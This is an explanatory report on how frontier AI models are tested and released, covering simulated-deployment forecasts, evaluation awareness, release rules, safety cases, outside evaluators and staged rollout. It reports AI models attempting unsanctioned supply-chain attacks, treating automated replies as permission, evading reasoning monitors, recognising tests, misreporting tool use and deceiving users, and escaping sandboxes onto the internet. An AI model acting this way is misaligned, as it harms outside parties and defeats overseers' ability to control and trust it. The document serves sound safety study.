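| GPT-5.5 (fewer scenarios) | None |
| Astra, in the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour in early tests | 26 of 50 |
| Astra, in the same ten, with a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope | 4 of 49 |

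Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the exact percentages and describes these runs as completed attacks, but Souly and colleagues also count attempts that the software's simulated owner blocked. However, some runs used up their budget at an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

The ten worst scenarios raised the overall rate of 29.2% only slightly. If they supplied a tenth of the runs and 52% of those ended in an attempt, the rate in the other 90 scenarios was about 27%. But the process that wrote all 100 had guidance on which situations were likely to produce the behaviour, so the overall rate cannot be used to estimate how often Astra would do this for an ordinary customer.

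The extra sentence about scope is easy to add and made a large difference, but 4 of 49 runs still failed. The true failure rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%.

Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs in the ten worst scenarios. The simulation always replied with a standard automatic message telling it to continue using its best judgement. In 44% of the runs, Astra treated this message as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written it. Many companies run agents overnight with nobody there to answer, and an automatic reply telling the agent to stop would be safer.

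OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order. Its safety overview of Astra reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, OpenAI said at launch that Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never had. Both rankings can be correct, since the two organisations used different scenarios. A model can learn to behave well in situations similar to its training and still behave badly in others. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which of its tests it had built after training and added that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

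The problem extends beyond OpenAI's models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed the incident in AISI's own testing, most of the models took unsanctioned actions in simulation, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so most often. When models held back, they sometimes cited the rules or the harm in their reasoning, and sometimes practical obstacles. A model that stops only because of a practical obstacle may carry on once it has better tools.

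### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has a model in use can take its test scenarios from real users' conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in use. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations to check the forecast.

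The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of prohibited content that OpenAI also tests with difficult prompts, the simulation was correct 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts were correct 54% of the time, little better than chance.

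A much simpler forecast for GPT-5.4 did about as well overall. It assumed that every kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Its advantage was in the categories that changed substantially, where it was closer in 8 of 11. Developers most need to know about those categories, although 11 categories from one release is a small sample.

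The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the live service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since changed the software it thinks was mainly responsible, so the explanation can be tested on a later release.

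Replay is harder when the model takes actions as well as produces text. An agent may open files, change them and send messages hundreds of times in one job, and each step depends on the last. Rebuilding the exact state of every system is often impractical, and connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI uses a language model to imitate the tools. For about 120,000 coding jobs by OpenAI staff, this model had the original transcript, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to some network services. A second model, acting as judge, then saw a real and a simulated version of the same work and had to pick the real one. Without these extra resources, the judge chose the simulation 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.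 However, both models were built on GPT-5.4, and a more capable judge might spot differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

Outsiders cannot obtain OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough for an outside tester to learn roughly which problems are common.

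OpenAI said in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it had begun using the method alongside red teaming and targeted tests. The shoe shop could do something similar with old chats between customers and staff, if it has the right to use them. But those customers thought they were writing to a person, and some may write differently to a machine.

### From 10,000 tests to 100 million uses

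Suppose a model gets through 10,000 simulated conversations without a failure. By the 3/n rule used for self-driving cars, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that allows:

100,000,000 × 3/10,000 = 30,000 failures a day

The developer would need 300 million tests without a failure to lower this limit to one failure a day. Even the limit of 30,000 a day assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the grader is perfect. If the grader detects only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 60,000 a day.

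Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replay can also miss rare failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. At 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times a day. They suggest estimating such risks with the importance sampling that developers use for cars.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information out of each test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model generates text partly at random, so the same question can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. An ordinary test would record a pass, but a developer can often calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the answer to appear. Jones and colleagues call this chance the question's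 elicitation probability, p.

Most of the danger usually comes from the few questions with the highest p, and a larger set of questions will probably contain a worse one. Extreme-value statistics, the study of the largest values in a sample, describes how that maximum grows. The researchers convert each probability into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

For the riskiest questions, the score should rise in a nearly straight line as the logarithm of the number of questions increases. The researchers fit a line through the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of questions expected after release. In practice this means that −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of questions grows tenfold. In this invented example, it falls by a quarter:

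| Number of questions | −ln p for the riskiest | Chance that it produces the harmful answer | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | Forecast |

A developer who asked 1,000 questions once each would very probably have seen no harmful answers. By the forecast, 100,000 questions would likely include one that draws a harmful answer about one time in 50, and anyone who found it could keep asking until it did. Continuing the tenfold rise between the first two rows would have given 10% instead of 2.1%, so the forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve.

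Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on questions about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 questions to predict how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been much larger. When 900 questions were used to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

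The method is useful for deciding whether a problem needs attention before release, but too imprecise to guarantee a failure rate. The tests used Claude models from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. The method assumes that questions after release come from the same mix as the test questions, and that people don't adapt their questions, as jailbreakers do.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

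Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It matters because the model may then behave differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.2%. If it recognises all of them, they will measure zero, and running more of the same tests won't reveal the misbehaviour.

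Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They showed finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the model's work will be overseen or graded.

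| Measure | Conventional tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model writes that someone is testing its alignment | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about oversight or grading | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The first row shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it was thinking about this while doing the work. Many of the clues that gave the tests away were simple, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The other two measures are closer to what testers care about, but they detect only what a model writes down. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning, mostly in tests where it was told to try, so a low count may become less reassuring as models improve.

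Awareness of being in a simulation can also make a model's behaviour look worse. Souly and colleagues found that Astra pointed out real mistakes in their simulation and sometimes used them to justify attacking. It appeared to do so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, which may explain part of the difference between them. But its judgement was unreliable. It once dismissed a file's digital fingerprint as fake, wrongly claiming that it had 63 characters instead of 64. It also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. A model that justifies an attack by wrongly deciding that nothing is real would be dangerous outside a simulation too.

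One remedy is to make the simulation more realistic. AISI gave its auditor a tool for calculating file fingerprints, which language models often get wrong. It also told the auditor to rewind and correct any reply that Astra had identified as inaccurate, and gave it more turns to do so. Astra still found errors. Hiding who runs the test is also difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a staff member, despite measures to prevent this.

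Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues. In OpenAI's replays, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in ordinary use. But old conversations contain few of the extreme situations that worry testers most, and they can't show how people will use an ability that earlier models lacked.

Testers with access to a model's internal activity can also look for patterns that appear when it processes a test, even if its output doesn't mention being tested. They could then weaken those patterns and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This method requires knowing what the patterns mean, and changing them may affect other behaviour. Most outside testers can't use it because they don't have the model's weights.

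### The dispute over contrived scenarios

Many of the most alarming results come from scenarios that testers wrote to provoke bad behaviour, and critics object that such scenarios force it. If a tester blocks every honest way to finish a task, leaves one dishonest way open and tells the model not to give up, the result may reflect the tester's choices more than the model's tendencies. Williams and colleagues make the milder criticism that the usual test prompts are a "deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs" and therefore provide little evidence of how often something will go wrong after release.

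AISI's Astra test is open to some of this criticism. Every run gave the model a difficult task after repeated failures, with apparent internet access and nobody to answer its questions. But Souly and colleagues checked the prompts and concluded that nothing in them encouraged an attack. The model could also stop and report failure, and in most runs it never tried to deliver malicious code.

Defenders of such tests reply that their purpose is to find out what a model can do under pressure, not to predict its ordinary behaviour. Developers also cannot wait for a rare disaster to occur in a random sample. And a scenario that looks artificial may be realistic. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, occurred after hundreds of agents faced impossible tasks and a gap in their sandbox, conditions that a critic might have dismissed in a test before July 2026. AISI modelled its scenarios on recent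 incidents for this reason, although scenarios copied from past incidents are unlikely to reveal a new kind of failure.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the two sides distinguish whether a behaviour is possible from how often it occurs. A single failure in a contrived scenario shows that the behaviour is possible, as long as the grader is right and the scenario gives the model an acceptable option. That is good reason for a developer to add a safeguard, but not a basis for estimating the behaviour's likelihood. Estimating likelihood requires a representative sample, such as replayed conversations, and even then the estimate covers only behaviour common enough to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues themselves want to keep stress tests for the rare cases that replay misses.

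Contrived scenarios are also useful for experiments because the tester can change one detail and hold the rest constant. Astra's drop from 26 attempts in 50 runs to 4 in 49 is convincing evidence that a clearer statement of scope helps in those ten scenarios. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker evidence about the models in general, since the two ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's scenarios.

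A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. If a model behaves well in a scenario it recognises as a test, the developer has learned little. A pass is more convincing if the scenario is realistic, earlier models failed it and the developer did not train on anything similar.

Other simulations measure models' abilities but not their inclinations. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The models had instructions to break in, so the result does not show whether they would do so unprompted. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack: no human defenders were watching, the network was small, and an error in its settings gave the models a better starting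 position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

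## Deciding whether to release

After testing, someone has to decide whether the results justify release. The shoe shop's manager could decide alone, because the agent made 0.6 wrong payments per 100 requests, below the shop's limit of 1 per 100. Frontier developers' thresholds are vaguer, so the outcome depends more on who makes the decision and who can overrule it.

### Rules set in advance

Developers decide beforehand what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, because it is harder to be strict once the model is ready to sell. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework used four levels of risk. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower.

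In the 2025 version, OpenAI instead listed what it must do at each threshold. A model that reaches High in biology needs safeguards against misuse before its public release, and tighter security during development. For a model that reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against the model's own misbehaviour before many staff use it. If a model reaches Critical, the company promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done.

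According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving the release, testing further or strengthening the protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from sandboxed research to use by staff, and another before its release to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which leaves unclear when it must do so.

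### Who can say no

OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but they answer to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. This committee is part of the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured the committee's powers when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025.

The committee has used its authority at least twice. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested two delays, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring. The committee's requests for more information had also held up other models, and Kolter said nobody had resisted. The public does not know which models were delayed or what was wrong with them.

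The coalition doubts that the committee is independent enough. The committee's members work part-time, and in September 2026 there was no public evidence that it had its own staff. Kolter was the only director of the foundation who did not also sit on the company's board. Any other committee member who voted to stop a release would be overruling a company they helped to run.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide responsibility for release decisions differently. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, reports that Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it, but that the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. At Google DeepMind, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to approve the response when a model reached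 a threshold. The policy gave three internal councils as examples, so Google could choose which of them to ask. Both companies have since revised their policies.

### When nobody can rule out a threshold

Tests may show that a model is clearly above or below a threshold, but they are often inconclusive when the model is near it. Under the precautionary rule, the developer then acts as if the model has crossed the threshold. The burden of proof is on the developer, as in the strong form of the precautionary principle.

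Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Level 3 of its safety policy at the time was for models that could substantially help someone with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but the model knew more about these weapons than its predecessors, and Anthropic could no longer clearly rule it out. It therefore released Opus 4 with the level 3 safeguards, which included filters for a narrow range of questions about weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

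Two months later OpenAI took a similar approach with ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was the threshold for High, but it treated the product as High anyway and switched on the corresponding safeguards, including constant monitoring for dangerous biology requests. The safeguards were ready in time partly because OpenAI had expected its models to reach the threshold and had announced its preparations in June. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, and was strengthening their use in cyber defence.

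GPT-6 Astra was a harder case because the threshold in question was Critical, at which OpenAI's rules also apply to development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after consulting experts and running a few days of internal tests that showed large gains in coding and hacking. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), many of the paused jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems nearly two weeks later, with safety research first in the queue.

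In September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and released it with limits on access to its most dangerous skills. The August alarm had been correct and gave the company about a month to prepare.

But OpenAI had not specified safeguards for a Critical model, the threshold it had to assume under the precautionary rule. Under the 2025 framework, it should have halted development until it had done so, but it halted only part of the work. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should have written down in advance, and that it declared Astra Critical without first updating the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* points out that much of the framework, which OpenAI was already rewriting, dated from 2023.

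### The cost of false alarms

If a model turns out to be harmless, the developer has paid for safeguards it did not need. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, L the expected harm that the safeguards would then prevent, and C their cost. The safeguards are worth having if:

p × L > C

Suppose the precautions cost $50 million in delays, extra computing and lost customers. If they would prevent $200 million in expected harm, they are worthwhile only if there is more than a 25% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If they would prevent $5 billion, a 1% chance is enough. For the worst disasters in OpenAI's framework, which cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the necessary probability could be a small fraction of 1%. It is therefore sensible to require precautions when a developer "cannot rule out" a catastrophic risk, though applying the same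 standard to ordinary faults would be expensive.

No test can reduce p to zero, so someone has to decide how small p must be to rule out a threshold. OpenAI's frameworks give no figure. A hurried developer could accept 5% and a cautious one 0.1%, and both could truthfully say they follow the rule.

Filters meant to prevent misuse also block some legitimate customers. Suppose people ask a model 10 million biology questions a day, 100 of which come from someone trying to make a weapon. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others would stop 95 dangerous questions and about 50,000 harmless ones. Many of the people blocked would be students, doctors and vaccine researchers. Filters on hacking questions cause a similar problem for people who defend computer networks, since they need to ask the same questions as attackers.

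Stricter controls also delay research, including safety research, so a pause meant to reduce risk can hold up work on reducing it.

A developer can correct a false alarm by relaxing the filters if better tests later show that the model is well below the threshold, but it cannot undo an attack. False alarms are hard to identify, however. If nobody misuses a model for a year, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous.

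### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument for why a system is safe enough to use, which a list of test scores does not provide. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties this argument to a given context, since an agent that is safe handling shoe refunds may not be safe handling mortgages. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases for decisions about development as well as deployment.

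The author starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller, checkable claims. Each needs evidence, such as a test result, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons the case might fail even though it looks convincing. For example, the evidence could be wrong, or correct but irrelevant to how people will use the system.

For the shoe shop, the main claim might be: "The agent is safe enough to pay refunds in our web chat without staff approval." The case for it could be as short as this:

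| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. At most one refund request in 100 ends in a wrong payment | The agent stayed below this limit with simulated customers, who resemble real ones | 30 wrong payments in 5,000 simulated requests |
| 2. The shop cannot lose more than €8,000 in a day | The payment system enforces the limit, and the agent cannot change it | Staff tried to exceed the limit and failed |
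| 3. The agent cannot reveal another customer's details | It receives only the order of the customer who has logged in | An inspection of the login system, and no leaks in 5,000 conversations |
| 4. Staff can stop the agent within half an hour of an alarm | The off switch is outside the model, and the person on call needs no permission to use it | A rehearsal at night |

Claims 2 to 4 depend mostly on ordinary software and on people, which the shop can check directly. Claim 1 is the weakest because it assumes that simulated customers resemble real ones. Chance alone is unlikely to overturn it, since 30 failures in 5,000 requests are compatible with a true rate of roughly 0.4 to 0.9 per 100, which is still under the limit.

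Suppose 100 of the 5,000 simulated customers were thieves, and 20 of them got money they were not owed. The other ten wrong payments went to honest customers, a rate of about 0.2%. The overall rate then depends on how many real customers are thieves:

wrong payments = 20% × share of thieves + 0.2% × share of honest customers

With 2% thieves, as in the simulation, this gives 0.6 wrong payments per 100 requests. With 4% it gives about 1.0, which is the limit, and with 10% it gives 2.2. The 2% figure is the shop's own guess, and the claim fails if the true share is more than about twice that.

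The €8,000 daily limit doesn't solve this. The shop normally refunds about €6,000 a day, so thieves could take another €1,500 without reaching the limit. If they spread their claims over the day, they wouldn't set off the hourly alarm either. In 30 days the shop would lose €45,000, even though claim 2 would have been true every day.

Running another 5,000 conversations with the same mix of customers would not help, but the shop could make the claim depend less on the number of thieves. It could pay automatically for a missing parcel only if the courier's records confirm the loss, and send all other cases to staff. If that cut the thieves' success rate from 20% to 2%, the agent would make fewer than 0.7 wrong payments per 100 requests even if a quarter of the customers were thieves.

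### Safety cases for frontier models

A frontier developer must make the same weak inference, that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in use, but has nothing like the courier's records to support it. Its model can also do far more things, and may recognise when it is being tested.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

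OpenAI's guidelines cover only training, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's suggestions include keeping agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, and limiting how often a model may recognise tests before the run has to stop. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alarm in time, the run would pause automatically.

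The separate vetoes would make these rules stricter than OpenAI's 2025 release rules, which let its leadership reject safety advice. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a serious flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if each also wrongly objects to 10% of sound runs, together they will block about 27% of sound runs. The real benefit would be smaller, because all three would read the same document and might believe the same mistaken argument.

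In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that fully adopting the guidelines would greatly improve on current practice, but he does not think they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, about the reliance on listing risks. He wants companies to treat attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, and he would give vetoes to the board and to technical staff so that a single layer of management does not hold them all.

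Bloomfield and Rushby's doubts about testing machine learning apply here too. Developers do not fully understand how a language model works, so the argument that it is safe has to rely mostly on tests. A safety case can make this weakness visible, but presenting the argument more neatly will not supply the missing evidence.

OpenAI nevertheless wants to give such arguments more weight. In a proposal reported in December 2026, it suggested that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to exceed an agreed limit on capability. For the first limit, companies would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

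### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day it published the training guidelines, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz that the new model had become worse in two respects. It was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority more often, by continuing with a task without asking permission or by using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that Jain said the model had become more persistent and "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had found the same persistence in the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

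OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the decision, but Beaumont does not name the person or committee that made it. Under the 2025 framework, the leadership would have made the decision unless the board's committee stepped in.

The decision was separate from OpenAI's halt to the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got onto the internet on 20 September. OpenAI later disclosed that the halt lasted 11 days. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models involved. OpenAI hoped to keep the base model (the version before reinforcement learning) and train it again for later GPT-6 models. By December, AISI had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

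The problems Jain described concern how the model behaved, so capability thresholds would not have caught them. A model can become less honest without becoming better at hacking or biology. A developer that checked only for dangerous capabilities could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with the same safeguards as its predecessor.

The case provides less evidence about how OpenAI would treat a dangerous model that customers would love, which would be a harder test. An agent that lies about its work is also a poor product, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

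### Testing by governments and private evaluators

Outside testers can find problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to see. The testers' usefulness depends on how much access they get, how long they have and whether they are allowed to publish what they find.

The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models by agreement with the developers and have no legal power to stop a release. AISI had substantial access to GPT-6 Astra for its supply-chain tests and published results unflattering to OpenAI. When OpenAI announced in August that "relevant government agencies" would test Astra, it did not name the agencies, say how long they would have or explain what would happen if they objected.

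Private evaluators work under contracts with the companies, and since autumn 2026 some have worked inside them. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, which Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes. The terms for OpenAI's four evaluators come mostly from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Evaluator | Access | Time | Publication |
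|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio | Limited reviews | Not stated | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More information | Not stated | No approval needed |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's, for six people | Not stated | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
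| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Under rules agreed with OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment tests, their results and selected models | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Not stated | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

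None of them can block a release. Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But those examiners have legal authority, while METR can only publish what it finds and hope that customers, journalists or politicians respond.

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR also has an unusually strong right to publish its findings. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. METR may then tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

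Redactions can still make a report hard to check. An earlier, separate METR investigation, published in November, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would have helped other companies speed up too. That may well be right, but readers have to trust METR on conclusions whose evidence they cannot see.

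### The dispute over embedded access

In September Anthropic promised to give evaluators access like that of employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz argues that the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November fall well short of that pledge. He approves of the four organisations and thinks their work will be useful, but he objects that their access to Slack and interviews is limited, their assignments are short, and none is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour, including an analysis of internal incidents, but was given only a study of one training run.

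Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agree with him. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that during his last week he watched outside assessors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and says nobody had a good answer. OpenAI dismissed the three over how they had shared information during an outside safety collaboration, which gives them reason to be critical of the company, but they also know more than most people about how such collaborations work.

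OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that access will deepen over time. This is a fair reason to start with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why the pilot offers less than Altman promised, especially since Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier.

Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But if an employee described an ignored alarm that left no written record, the public might learn only that Apollo had been unable to confirm something.

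Mowshowitz makes a milder version of the same complaint about Anthropic. Mowshowitz points out that even a company with good intentions has trade secrets to protect, so full employee access is difficult and awkward to give. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes making risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators a legal requirement. Mowshowitz supports the idea but doubts it would achieve much on its own, because a reluctant company could write a risk report that met the rules but revealed very little.

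## Releasing in stages and keeping a way back

In a staged release, the developer gives a model to successively larger groups and checks the results before each expansion. Testing therefore continues after the model leaves the sandbox, and a fault that appears early affects fewer people.

### From the sandbox to the public

OpenAI divides the life of a frontier model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The safety reviews between these stages differ because each move gives the model access to more people and systems. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes what OpenAI checks.

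During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust the model's training to prevent harm.

Before staff may use the model for real work, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. A model that writes "I will fake this result" in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that fakes the result without mentioning it. Some tests check for a particular failure, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of coding work to see how the new model tends to behave. OpenAI also adds the filters against cyber and biological misuse that the public version will have.

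External deployment requires more alignment and safety tests, automated attacks on the safeguards and a published report on the results. For its most capable models, OpenAI also brings in outside testers and rereads the alerts from internal deployment. After release, its investigators look for misuse across several accounts, which a filter that checks one request at a time would miss.

A developer can release a model externally in stages, first to selected partners, then to a small share of ordinary users, then to everyone. Before partners get the model, the developer should know who they are and be able to cut off their access. Before the trial with ordinary users, it needs a record of how the old version performs and a way to move people back to it. Before the full release, the trial results should be within limits the developer set in advance.

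Each new group of users may reveal faults that the last one did not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long-running tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole tasks as well as single actions, and then restored limited access.

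But internal use can also harm outsiders. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, an OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares such incidents to an aeroplane on a test flight crashing onto people who were not passengers.

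A developer may also stop between steps. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed the public release of its latest model by six weeks and limited staff use of it. Anthropic had found that its filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable models. Amodei said the delay could continue if the company was not satisfied by January.

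### What a million sessions can reveal

Suppose a trial release consists of 1 million sessions, and each has the same small chance, p, of a certain failure:

expected failures = 1,000,000 × p

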